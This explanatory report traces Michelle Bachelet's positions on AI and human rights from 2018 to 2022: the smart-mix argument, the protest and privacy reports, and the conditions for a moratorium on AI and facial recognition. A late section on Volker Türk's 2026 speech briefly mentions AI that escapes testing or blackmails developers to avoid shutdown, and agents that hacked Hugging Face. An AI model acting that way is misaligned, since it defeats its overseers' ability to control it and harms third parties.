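# Michelle Bachelet on the risks of AI as UN human rights chief, 2018–2022

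## What was Bachelet's role, and what did she say about AI before 2021?

Michelle Bachelet is a Chilean physician and politician who served as United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights from 1 September 2018 to 31 August 2022. Before that, she served two terms as President of Chile and was the first director of UN Women, the UN body for gender equality. According to the University of Geneva's *Les droits humains dans une nouvelle ère* (2018), she has a medical degree in surgery, with a specialisation in paediatrics and public health. As High Commissioner she spoke often about artificial intelligence, surveillance and discrimination. In September 2021 she called on states to suspend the sale and use of AI systems until adequate safeguards were in place, as UN News reported in *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021). Her reasoning on AI goes back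 to her first months in the post.

### The office and its powers

The High Commissioner is the UN's senior human rights official, nominated by the Secretary-General and approved by the General Assembly. The High Commissioner leads the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR), which had 71 presences around the world in November 2018, according to OHCHR's *Annual report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. When Bachelet introduced the Office's work to the General Assembly in October 2018, she listed its tasks as monitoring and reporting, public and private advocacy, standard-setting, technical help to governments and support for other UN human rights bodies, according to the Assembly's record of the meeting.

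Nothing on that list involves making or enforcing binding law. A High Commissioner cannot order a police force to switch off its cameras, fine a company or enter a country that refuses access. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 19th meeting* (2020) reports Georgia's complaint in October 2019 that Russia and the authorities it backed had once again denied Bachelet's staff access to Abkhazia and Tskhinvali, two regions outside Georgian control. Money is another limit. Bachelet told the same meeting that human rights received only a very small percentage of the UN's regular budget, although they are one of the organisation's three pillars. She ended with a blunter "give us funds", according to Danica Damplo's *Prevention first and foremost*, an account of the meeting for the think tank Universal Rights Group.

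The Human Rights Council is a separate body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. It meets in Geneva and adopts non-binding resolutions, which can ask the High Commissioner for a report on a theme. In 2018, before Bachelet took office, the Council passed resolution 38/11, which asked for a report on new technologies and protests. The Office then invited contributions from states, UN agencies, national human rights institutions and civil society groups, and the result was OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020). Such reports are published under the High Commissioner's name, but governments can ignore the recommendations except where these restate their existing treaty duties.

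Bachelet used several legal terms throughout her statements. A moratorium is a suspension that lasts until stated conditions are met, whereas a ban has no such end. A state may interfere with a right only if the interference has a basis in law and passes the test of necessity and proportionality, which requires it to serve a legitimate aim, be the least intrusive way of achieving that aim, and do no more harm than good. Police might pass this test if they filmed one corner of a march because they had good reason to expect a shooting there, but would probably fail it if they stored the face of everyone who attended, since a less intrusive option was available.

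Human rights due diligence is a continuing process by which a state or company identifies, prevents and mitigates the harm its activities may do to people's rights. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A single test before launch is not enough, because a product's effects depend on who buys it and how they later use it.

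### First statements, 2018

As soon as Bachelet took office in 2018, the digital rights organisation Access Now warned her in an open letter that facial recognition and machine learning were increasing states' surveillance powers. It wanted early intervention to protect the communities most at risk.

Bachelet gave her first major speech on the digital world on 14 November 2018 at the University of Geneva, during a Human Rights Week that her Office helped to organise. The week focused that year on protecting rights in the digital age, according to the Geneva Academy (2018), though the university had advertised her lecture more broadly, as being about threats to multilateralism and the erosion of shared values. Bachelet (2018), in *Human Rights in a New Era*, opened by saying that the week's programme raised topics the whole human rights community would have to grapple with, "as a new digital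 landscape comes into sharper focus around us". She used the phrase again in a speech to the Council on 9 September 2019, republished by the Human Rights Initiative, when she named the "new digital landscape" among the new issues facing her Office.

Bachelet (2018) made a more definite claim on 6 December 2018 in her statement *70th Anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. She argued that the Declaration, the 1948 text on which most later human rights treaties are based, had survived "the advent of dramatic new technologies" that its drafters could not have foreseen. She added that it supplies the principles needed to govern artificial intelligence. On this view, the world already has a moral framework for AI and needs to apply it. Her later statements about AI all build on that premise.

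### The "smart mix" argument of April 2019

On 16 April 2019, Bachelet spoke at a one-day conference at Stanford University. The programme in Stanford PACS's *The Future of Human-Centered AI* (2019) listed her alongside Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer. Salesforce, Microsoft, Google and Facebook were there to present their own practices for responsible AI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Conference focuses on responsible use of artificial intelligence, private sector practices* (2019). Bachelet urged companies not to build new tools without weighing their impact. A news report reposted on humanrightsdefenders.blog quotes her as telling developers, "Please embody the human rights approach when you are developing technology".

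During the same visit to Silicon Valley, she met senior executives from Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. Her Office then issued a press release on 24 April. The extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to adopt "smart mix"* (2019) contain her most complete argument from these years.

Bachelet said technological advances were producing "unforeseen and possibly overwhelming threats to human rights", and that the world must not underestimate how quickly it needed answers. She said the UN's human rights framework was already endorsed worldwide, so governments and companies anywhere could appeal to it as a common standard. Rules based on ethics, she said, would vary widely between countries and cultures, and ethics could "more easily be misused or ignored".

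Bachelet argued that letting companies regulate themselves would give them too much power and lead each to take its own approach in a field that needs industry-wide regulation. She said states should therefore act, using a "smart mix of measures". The term comes from the commentary on the Guiding Principles, where it means a combination of national and international measures, some mandatory and some voluntary. She also said businesses and civil society had to help work out the policies.

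The weakest step in this argument is the claim of worldwide agreement, because states have endorsed the same texts but disagree sharply about what those texts require. At the October 2019 meeting mentioned above, according to the UN General Assembly's record, China's delegate said that its counter-terrorism measures in Xinjiang "were not human rights issues", while the United States wanted Bachelet to have unhindered access to the region. Human rights law still has an advantage over ethics in such disputes because it has a written text and expert committees to interpret it.

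A right also does not by itself settle an engineering decision. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of outside experts, accepted in 2019 that rights apply online as they do offline. In the text that the Internet Governance Forum posted as *Human Rights and Human Agency*, however, the panel conceded that in many cases it is "far from obvious" how pre-digital laws and treaties should work in practice. A treaty that protects privacy does not set a tolerable error rate for a face-matching system, but a professional code can, and the code can be revised when the technology changes.

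Ethics codes also have the advantage of speed, because a company can adopt one in weeks and apply it to products that no legislature has looked at. Smith gave an example at Stanford when he described how Microsoft had turned down sales of facial recognition on human rights grounds, apparently without any law requiring it to. Ethics and rights also don't necessarily conflict. In the same month, an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that were based on fundamental rights.

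However, Microsoft's restraint bound only Microsoft. That April, according to Digital Watch's *Internet governance in April 2019* (2019), AI researchers were signing a letter calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement agencies. A police force that one supplier turns away can try another. Bachelet's objection to self-regulation is strong on this point, and it would remain strong even if every company's code were excellent, because there would still be many codes and no common minimum.

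By 2019 much of the industry accepted some regulation. *Emerging technologies and human rights*, a session summary from EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, recorded that all participants, including the private sector, agreed that digital technologies needed a form of regulation but disagreed on its scope and how binding it should be. The phrase "smart mix" does not settle that dispute because it leaves open which measures should be mandatory.

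The April press release also announced a project to help technology companies put human rights principles into practice. It became the B-Tech project, through which the UN Human Rights Office develops guidance on applying the Guiding Principles to digital technology. The Geneva Internet Platform's overview of the Office's digital work, *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, covers B-Tech along with later work on generative AI. Bachelet objected to companies setting the standard by themselves, but because B-Tech was voluntary, she still depended on their cooperation to put a shared standard into effect.

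### New York and Geneva, autumn 2019

Bachelet repeated the argument on 15 October 2019 before the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, after several delegations asked about technology. Romania asked how artificial intelligence could benefit human rights without violating them. Canada mentioned that Bachelet had recently met AI businesses, researchers and civil society groups in Montreal, and asked for specific examples of how the existing human rights framework could guide decisions on AI.

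According to the UN General Assembly's summary, Bachelet replied that the work under way with technology developers included removing gender and racial bias from recruitment and facial recognition platforms. She also backed the High-level Panel's proposal that the UN bring governments, companies and others together to find a common solution, "as opposed to relying on corporate ethics offices". The AP news agency quoted her as saying "The technology is going too fast". In AP's account, she sounded more tentative about the remedy than she had in April, saying that many people were asking "do we need some regulations?"

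According to the same AP report, Bachelet illustrated bias among developers by saying that white men make up 80% of Silicon Valley's algorithm developers, and that very few of the others have Latin American or African roots. AP paraphrases the remark and gives no source for the statistic. It dates the meeting only to a Tuesday, but the countries and topics in its account match the UN record for 15 October 2019, which was a Tuesday. The figure does not appear in the UN record, but this is only weak evidence that she didn't say it, because a summary record condenses what speakers say.

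The 80% figure is doubtful. If it were right, women and non-white men together would make up only a fifth of these developers, which is hard to reconcile with the large number of engineers of Asian descent in Silicon Valley. Bachelet may have had a narrower group in mind, or combined separate figures for race and sex. The figure is best treated as an unsourced remark. Her point that few developers come from the groups most exposed to biased systems does not depend on it.

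Two days later, on 17 October, she gave the keynote at a public event in New York called *Human Rights in the Digital Age: Can they Make a Difference?* New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice hosted it with Amnesty International and the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston. (The Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts; they do not work for the High Commissioner.) Bachelet then joined a panel with Alston, the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, Amnesty's secretary general Kumi Naidoo and Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The organisers shared her distrust of self-regulation. They wrote that many efforts to curb digital excesses were "entirely voluntary, based in malleable conceptions of ethics", and relied on technical fixes promoted by the firms those efforts were meant to restrain.

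On 25 November, Bachelet again spoke to a business audience, at the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva (Bachelet, 2019, *Opening Statement by Michelle Bachelet, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights*). The forum is the annual meeting on the Guiding Principles that underlie B-Tech.

### The June 2020 report on protests

Canada had asked for specific examples of human rights law applied to AI. The Office's report on protests, dated 24 June 2020, contains a detailed one in its section on facial recognition, which applies the test of legality, necessity and proportionality. Much of the report covers other matters, such as internet shutdowns and less-lethal weapons, and it also describes how technology has helped people organise marches and document abuses.

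Facial recognition turns an image of a face into a digital template and compares it with other templates in a database. The system calculates the probability that two templates belong to the same person, and its users decide how high that probability must be to count as a match. A lower threshold catches more of the people the police are looking for, but also more innocent people. OHCHR warned that even low error rates could wrongly flag hundreds of people. At a march of 100,000, a false-match rate of half a per cent would produce 500 false matches. OHCHR also cited research by Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji as evidence that accuracy was lower for women and people with dark skin.

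Even with better software, live facial recognition would take away some protection against identification that people in a crowd used to have. This affects everyone within range of the camera, whether or not the police suspect them of anything, and people who fear identification may stay at home. OHCHR noted doubts, raised in a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, about whether using the technology at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate. It advised that authorities should generally not record participants, with exceptions where there were concrete signs of serious crime.

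Paragraph 53 (j) of the report asks states for a moratorium on facial recognition "in the context of peaceful assemblies". It is to last at least until the responsible authorities can demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. States must also have carried out five further recommendations:

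- conduct human rights due diligence before deployment and throughout the life of the tools;
- set up effective, independent and impartial oversight, and consider requiring an independent body's authorisation before each use;
- pass strict privacy and data protection laws that cover the collection, retention and analysis of personal data, including facial templates;
- be transparent about use, which includes consulting the public and experts and disclosing the suppliers and the accuracy of the tools;
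- ask any private companies involved to carry out due diligence of their own, and to build data protection and non-discrimination into the technology.

The authorities that want to use the technology must prove that they meet the conditions, and the words "at least" make the list a minimum. OHCHR gave no figure for what counts as a "significant" accuracy problem and did not say who decides when a state has met the conditions.

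Paragraph 53 (h) goes further by calling on states never to use facial recognition to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly. The most likely reading is that this prohibition is permanent, while the moratorium covers other uses, such as searching for a suspect in a serious crime.

The public presentation was milder. Two of Bachelet's senior staff, Peggy Hicks and Mona Rishmawi, held the OHCHR press conference on 25 June 2020, and UN News' *Digital tools being used to track people as never before* led with the moratorium. In her own statement, carried by the Bangladeshi agency UNB, Bachelet opposed the use of facial recognition at peaceful protests "without essential safeguards regarding transparency, data protection, and oversight". Read alone, that sentence implies that safeguards would make the practice acceptable, but her Office had recommended against using it to identify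 peaceful protesters even with safeguards.

The report includes a second call for a moratorium, this one on exports of surveillance technology. David Kaye, then the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, had called on states to stop granting export licences until technical restrictions confined the tools to lawful purposes, or until states could ensure that exports went only to countries where an independent judicial body must authorise each use. "The High Commissioner supports this call", OHCHR wrote. By June 2020, Bachelet had backed conditional halts to a use of AI and to a trade in surveillance tools, though each was limited to a particular technology or market.

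## What did the September 2021 call for a moratorium ask for, and who made it?

Bachelet asked governments for two moratoriums on consecutive days in September 2021. On the 14th she proposed suspending the trade in surveillance technology, after revelations about the spyware Pegasus. On the 15th her Office published a report and a press release calling for a suspension of high-risk AI. Some news stories treated the two as one, and others exaggerated the second as a call to halt all AI.

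### The Pegasus statements

Spyware is software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer. In July 2021, a consortium of media organisations reported widespread abuse of Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. Pegasus gives its operator access to a phone's messages, photos and emails, and can record calls and switch on the microphone. According to UN News' *Pegasus*, the journalists had a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, reportedly of people of interest to the company's clients, including some governments.

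Bachelet responded on 19 July, calling the apparent scale of the spying "extremely alarming". She said the use of such tools could be justified only in investigations of serious crimes and grave security threats. If the allegations were even partly true, she said, that "red line has been crossed again and again with total impunity". She asked governments to stop unlawful surveillance immediately and to regulate the distribution, use and export of the technology. In UN News' account she did not ask for a moratorium, although her Office had supported a halt to export licences in its June 2020 report on protests.

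A group of UN special rapporteurs went further in August. Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* reports that they called for a global moratorium on the sale and transfer of "life-threatening" surveillance technologies and warned against letting the industry become a "human rights-free zone".

Bachelet took up their proposal on 14 September, when she addressed the legal affairs committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Wire's *Spyware Like Pegasus Is 'Incompatible With Human Rights'* prints her full text. "It is time for a pause", she said, and asked governments for a moratorium on selling or transferring surveillance tools until "compliance with human rights standards can be guaranteed". She wanted states to use the time to work on export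 controls and strengthen their privacy laws. She also mentioned Candiru, a rival spyware that had reportedly targeted at least 100 human rights defenders and journalists in at least 10 countries, suggesting that the problem went beyond one company.

This moratorium covered trade but not use. A government that had already bought Pegasus could have kept using it, subject to the ordinary test of necessity and proportionality, though Bachelet said that government hacking on the reported scale was "never going to meet these criteria". She did not mention artificial intelligence in her address.

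### The report and its launch

Work on the AI report began long before the Pegasus story broke. The Human Rights Council requested the report in resolution 42/15, adopted on 26 September 2019, according to Cocito and De Hert in *United Nations*. The resolution asked the High Commissioner to hold an expert seminar on how AI might affect privacy without proper safeguards, then report back. The seminar took place online in May 2020. The report was due at the Council's session that autumn but came out a year late, as OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021). It is dated 13 September 2021, and the Office released it two days later.

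Bachelet's own words on 15 September come from the accompanying press release, which the New Zealand news site Scoop reposted in full as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021). In her quoted remarks, she says states should place moratoriums on "the use of potentially high risk technology". The moratorium on sales and the call for a ban appear only in the Office's paraphrase of her position, but this matters little in practice because the report, issued in her name, contains both. Some of her quoted sentences match the report almost word for word, including the principle that a higher risk to human rights calls for stricter legal requirements.

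Bachelet was not one of the announced speakers at the press conference. The Office's media advisory, reposted as Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), said that she would "issue" the report and that two of her staff would brief journalists at 14:00. They were Peggy Hicks, the Office's director of thematic engagement, and Tim Engelhardt, a human rights officer in its Rule of Law and Democracy Section. UN Geneva's *OHCHR Hybrid press conference* (2021) lists only these two speakers. AP, which covered the event, wrote that Hicks presented the report and that Bachelet spoke "in a statement".

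Several news accounts misreported how Bachelet made the call. AFP's *UN urges moratorium on AI tech that threatens rights* (2021) described her as "presenting a fresh report". Deutsche Welle's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021), which credited AFP and AP as its sources, placed her at the press conference and quoted her as warning of "catastrophic events". The press release has "catastrophic, effects" and does not contain the word "events". Biometric Update's *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public* placed the same remarks at the Council of Europe hearing, but they are not in the text of her address. That mistake probably came from the UN News story of 15 September, which describes the hearing directly after quoting the press release.

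The Nation Thailand's *U.N. pushed for moratorium on uses of artificial intelligence* (2021) made a more serious mistake by attributing the report to the Human Rights Council. The call for a moratorium came from the High Commissioner and her Office. The Council had asked for a report on the subject, but its member states had not approved the contents.

### What Hicks and Engelhardt said

Hicks told journalists that the call was "not about not having AI". AP quoted her as saying that AI in areas critical to human rights has "got to be done the right way", and that no framework yet ensured this. According to UN News, she said the harms were already happening and would "multiply with scale and speed" without far-reaching changes. As evidence of existing harm, she cited court cases in the United States and Australia in which, in AP's words, AI "had been wrongly applied".

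Engelhardt called the situation "dire" and said it had worsened over the years. He welcomed the European Union's moves to tighten its rules and the growth of voluntary commitments. According to UN News, he also said that the Office did not expect a solution within the coming year, but that without first steps now "many people in the world will pay a high price".

The report does not name any country as an offender in facial recognition. Journalists asked about China, which has used the technology for surveillance in Xinjiang. The main authors replied that naming countries was outside their mandate and could even be counterproductive, AP reported. Hicks said only that "in the Chinese context, as in other contexts", the Office was concerned about transparency and about discriminatory uses aimed at particular communities. This caution may have helped the Office keep talking to governments, but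 it also allowed every government to assume that the report was about other countries.

Hicks also addressed a possible conflict of interest. Microsoft, which supported limits on the riskiest uses of AI, had given the Office money to improve its use of technology. She said the Office had paid for the report from its regular budget.

### The three parts of the call

The formal recommendations to states are in paragraph 59 of the 2021 report. Sub-paragraphs (c) and (d) ask states to:

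- ban AI applications that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law;
- place moratoriums on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- impose a moratorium on the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces.

The ban would cover uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. Paragraph 45 gives two examples: social scoring of individuals by governments, and AI systems that sort people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour, and a government could use the ratings to deny them services or privileges. The footnotes cite mostly European sources for these examples, including a submission from the European Union and a joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities.

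Other passages imply further prohibitions. OHCHR says that welfare offices may not require biometric identification from claimants without offering an alternative, because this would be disproportionate. It also says that a state or company should abandon a use of AI if due diligence finds that it is incompatible with human rights and that there is no meaningful way to reduce the harm. OHCHR does not include emotion recognition, which is meant to infer feelings from facial expressions, among its examples of uses to ban. But it says that the technology lacks a solid scientific basis and that its use by public authorities risks undermining several rights.

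The second part, on high-risk AI, is the broadest and the least clearly defined. Paragraph 45 explains the reasoning: assessing and addressing risks takes time, so states should suspend potentially high-risk technology in the meantime. However, the report has no list of high-risk systems and no procedure for identifying them. It does list sectors that should have priority in regulation because the stakes for individuals are particularly high:

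- law enforcement, national security and criminal justice;
- social protection, employment and health care;
- education and the financial sector.

If every AI system in these sectors counted as high-risk, the moratorium would stop a hospital from using software to schedule appointments. Counting only systems already proven to cause serious harm would defeat its purpose, which is to prevent harm while the assessment is still going on. The best reading falls between these and depends on what a system decides about people, so the moratorium would cover software that ranks job applicants but not a scheduling tool. States would still have had to draw that line themselves, and governments that want to use a system have an incentive to classify it as low-risk.

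The third part extends the June 2020 moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful assemblies to all public spaces and to any technology that identifies people remotely by a bodily feature, which can include their gait or voice. It suspends only the use of such systems, so a company could still sell them unless the systems also fell under the moratorium on high-risk AI.

Bachelet asked for less on facial recognition than some European officials wanted. In June 2021, Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice president for digital policy, had suggested that democracies should rule out both social scoring and the "broad, blanket use of remote biometric identification in public space", AP reported. Bachelet called for banning social scoring but only suspending remote biometric recognition, though her report welcomed "recent efforts to limit or ban" its real-time use.

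### When could a moratorium end?

A moratorium's strictness depends largely on the conditions for ending it. The 2021 report states these conditions in three different ways, and the spyware address gives a fourth version.

| Text | What states should suspend | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Address of 14 September | Sale and transfer of surveillance technology | Compliance with human rights standards "can be guaranteed" |
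| 2021 report, paragraph 45 | Use of potentially high-risk technology, such as remote real-time facial recognition | It is certain that its use "cannot violate human rights" |
| 2021 report, paragraph 59 (c) | Sale and use of high-risk AI systems | Adequate safeguards are in place |
| 2021 report, paragraph 59 (d) | Use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces | At least until authorities demonstrate compliance with privacy and data protection standards, no significant accuracy problems and no discriminatory impacts, and states implement five recommendations from June 2020 |

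An example shows how different these conditions are. Suppose police install face-recognition cameras in a station used by 200,000 people a day. The software compares each face with a watchlist and makes one false match per million faces in every ethnic group. It would raise about one false alarm every five days.

This system would pass the accuracy condition in paragraph 59 (d). It might still fail on discrimination, because the police could fill the watchlist mainly with members of one minority even if error rates were equal. Whether it met privacy standards would depend on which ones apply. Police could satisfy many data protection laws by deleting the faces of anyone not on the list, but the international right to privacy also requires any interference to be necessary and proportionate.

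In paragraph 27, OHCHR argues that remote biometric recognition "dramatically increases" the ability of authorities to identify and track people systematically, and so undermines people's ability "to go about their lives unobserved". Better accuracy makes this problem worse, because a system that rarely mistakes one person for another is better at following someone across a city.

The "adequate safeguards" in paragraph 59 (c) could overcome the objection to tracking in some cases. For example, a judge might authorise a search for one kidnapped child, in one station, for six hours, using software that immediately discards every other face. Permanent scanning with a long watchlist would be much harder to defend, whatever the error rate.

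Read literally, paragraph 45 would rule out even the search for the child, because the police could add a journalist to the watchlist the next morning, and no law or technical restriction can make such misuse impossible. Nor can any restriction make it impossible to misuse ordinary cameras and patrol cars, so a condition that use "cannot violate human rights" would turn the moratorium into a permanent ban. The Office probably meant something weaker, such as that the law must prohibit any use that violates rights. Paragraph 59, which contains the formal recommendations, is the better guide to what Bachelet wanted.

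Meeting the conditions in paragraph 59 (d) would not make every use lawful either. Paragraph 59 (b) separately requires any interference with rights through AI to be necessary and proportionate, and under paragraph 39 this test can rule out a measure entirely. The station system could therefore be released from the moratorium and still be illegal for most of what the police might want to do with it.

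The press release's conditions for biometric systems covered accuracy, discrimination and data protection but left out the five recommendations from 2020, such as independent oversight. AP's summary also left them out. A reader of either could conclude that a better algorithm and a privacy policy would be enough.

The burden of proof, which again lies with the authorities, may have been the strictest element in practice. Computer Weekly describes a British case that shows how hard such proof can be to provide. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not properly considered whether the technology might discriminate. The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, had refused to reveal the details needed for testing. Without them, a police force could not show that the technology had no discriminatory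 impacts, even if that were true. But the 2021 report, like the one from 2020, leaves open who decides whether the authorities comply. If they could certify themselves, the condition would be much less strict.

Some campaigners thought no conditions could make facial recognition acceptable. Thorbecke (2021), in *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech*, quoted Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, who compared the technology with nuclear and biological weapons and said it "cannot be effectively regulated, it must be banned". Greer also claimed to agree with the report's conclusion, but a moratorium with conditions for ending it assumes that regulation might work for at least some uses. Greer's argument is stronger against permanent camera networks, which a later government could use for new purposes, than against a short search supervised by a judge.

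### How headlines shortened the call

Reports of the call often left out its limit to high-risk systems, beginning with the UN's own news service. The UN News story opens with Bachelet asking states to suspend the sale and use of "artificial intelligence (AI) systems", without limiting this to high-risk ones. Taken literally, this would include spam filters and translation software.

The press release asked for a moratorium only on AI systems "that pose a serious risk". Voice of America's *UN Rights Chief Calls for Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Systems* left that limit out of its headline. Its first sentence said Bachelet wanted a moratorium on AI systems, "which she says pose a serious risk to human rights". The comma before "which" makes the sentence attribute the risk to all AI systems.

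Michigan Public's *The U.N. Warns That AI Can Pose A Threat To Human Rights*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR, also described a moratorium on AI systems in general and said Bachelet had "suggested that the harms it could bring outweigh the positives". Nothing in the press release supports that second claim; she called AI's power to serve people "undeniable" and made no overall comparison of benefits and harms. The story also quoted her remark about an "unprecedented level of surveillance" as if it were about AI, but she had made it the day before at the Pegasus hearing.

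Other outlets narrowed the call instead. Wyrich named only one technology in the headline *UN calls for immediate halt to use of facial recognition*, though the article gave the wider version. DW's phrase "some AI systems" is accurate and only one word longer than "AI systems".

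## What did "negative, even catastrophic, effects" mean, and did the evidence support it?

The phrase comes from the second paragraph of the 2021 report. After calling AI a potential "tremendous force for good", OHCHR warned that it could also have "negative, even catastrophic, effects if deployed without sufficient regard" to its impact on human rights. Bachelet's version in the press release on Scoop differs only slightly, for example with "used" instead of "deployed". The report does not use the word "catastrophic" again, and OHCHR never defined it.

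Bachelet said that careless use of AI could have catastrophic effects, which she placed at the far end of a range, but she did not predict a catastrophe.

The harms described in the rest of the report are the best clue to what the Office meant. They include police suspecting the wrong person, welfare agencies treating innocent claimants as fraudsters, hiring software rejecting qualified women, and governments tracking everyone who walks through a public square. In each case, people or institutions harm others by using AI. The report does not mention human extinction or AI that escapes its makers' control. This focus fits Peggy Hicks's remark at the launch, reported by UN News, that the harms were already happening.

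The Office also used "AI" very broadly. It noted that no definition is generally accepted, and applied the term to technologies that let computers "complement or replace specific tasks otherwise performed by humans", such as making decisions. This includes machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, but also formulas that officials write by hand. Some of the cases below count as AI only in this broad sense.

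### Türk's "existential risk"

Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk, used much stronger language five years later. In his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September (*HRC63*, Türk 2026), he sided with people in the AI industry who fear that the most advanced systems could become an "existential risk to humanity". He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, independent verification, and red lines agreed between the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains.

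Farge (2026), in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, reported for Reuters that Türk did not elaborate on the nature of the risks. But Türk's next sentence strongly suggests what he meant, because he said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". A UN News story, republished by Global Issues as *AI* (2026), likewise said the warning was about systems so powerful that their developers could no longer control them.

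His spokeswoman described less extreme outcomes. She told Farge that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and pointed to a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face.

A week after the speech, Türk used the term more loosely in an open letter. He wrote of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives" and named threats to the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Together, these statements describe a loss of control over AI that could threaten humanity as a whole, but they do not explain how it would do so.

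This was a recent change of emphasis. In an interview with UN News (2026) that February, Türk had talked about hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar, addictive products, disinformation, and online misogyny that was driving women out of politics. In the September speech he added a new fear, but he still raised older ones about AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

The harms in Bachelet's report can happen while an AI system remains fully under its owner's control, such as when a government tracks dissidents with software that works as intended. Her 2021 phrase was therefore not an early version of Türk's warning.

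### How AI causes harm, according to the report

The report's explanation starts with data. AI systems typically need a lot of it, which gives companies and governments a reason to collect more and keep it longer. Data brokers then merge and resell it, largely out of public view. One danger is a data breach. OHCHR cited the one at Equifax, a credit bureau that agreed to pay $575 million as part of a settlement. Merging data can also reveal who an "anonymous" record belongs to. A hospital file without names may still contain a birth date and a postcode, and a second database may link both to a name.

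Software can also infer things that people never disclosed. OHCHR's examples ranged from when the residents of a neighbourhood wake up to an individual's mental and physical condition. These inferences can expose someone's illness or political views, or lead an agency to act on a false belief about them if the inference is wrong. OHCHR warned that a prediction alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability.

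Biased data makes some groups more likely than others to suffer such errors. Suppose drug offences are equally common in two districts, but police patrol one twice as heavily and so record 200 offences there and 100 in the other. Software that learns from these records will rate the more heavily patrolled district as twice as risky. If commanders respond by sending more patrols there, next year's records will seem to confirm the forecast, even if nobody involved intended to discriminate.

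Opacity makes all of this harder to correct. OHCHR attributed it to the complexity of the systems, deliberate secrecy by governments and companies, and machine-learning models whose patterns may be difficult or impossible to explain. The remedies differ because a government can end secrecy by publishing a formula, but publishing a model with millions of parameters explains little by itself. The Office noted that AI systems need not be completely opaque and recommended more research on explaining them.

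Finally, scale can turn a small error rate into a large number of errors. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, and 100 of them belong to people the police want. The software detects all 100, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

- 999,900 innocent people × 0.1% = about 1,000 false alarms;
- 100 correct alerts + 1,000 false alarms = 1,100 alerts;
- 1,000 ÷ 1,100 = about 91%.

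So ten of every eleven alerts are wrong, even though the software wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people. This happens because innocent people outnumber wanted people by almost 10,000 to one. If only ten wanted people passed the cameras, 99% of alerts would be wrong. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.01% would help a great deal, but with 100 wanted people in the crowd, half the alerts would still be wrong.

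The harm depends on what the officer does next. An officer who compares the two photographs and lets the person walk on has intruded only briefly, but one who trusts the "99.9%" may arrest someone who is very probably innocent.

### What the cases showed

The best-documented case in the report is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. It let authorities combine data they had previously kept separate, including records on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and it flagged people for investigation. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges particularly objected that the state had not disclosed the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked.

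OHCHR added that the tool targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods, "leading to de facto discrimination". The court, more cautiously, recognised a risk of discrimination but could not determine, without seeing the model, whether the state had done enough to prevent it. The court found that SyRI intruded unjustifiably on privacy, but not that a particular number of people had been wrongly accused or that anyone had lost benefits because of it. SyRI was AI in the Office's sense because it partly automated the selection of suspects. It is less clear whether it used machine learning, again because the model was secret.

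The report also mentions AI systems that predicted students' grades during the pandemic and discriminated against those from public schools and poorer neighbourhoods. OHCHR named no country and cited no source, but the description fits England in 2020. After the government cancelled exams, the regulator Ofqual used a formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. The formula lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Teachers' grades counted for more where a school had few students in a subject, which favoured private schools because they tend to have small classes.

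Ofqual said its analysis found no evidence that the process introduced bias. But a strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade because of how earlier students had performed, which is unfair even if there was no bias on average. The formula used conventional statistics, and few engineers would call it AI. The government abandoned the results within days, and students received their teachers' grades if these were higher, but some had already lost university places.

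OHCHR cited an analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks, which found none fit for clinical use. Its source, a 2021 article in *MIT Technology Review*, described one model trained on chest scans of patients who were either standing or lying down. Seriously ill patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to predict severity from their position. Most of the tools in the analysis were also AI in the narrow sense. The finding shows that the tools were poor, but not how many patients they harmed.

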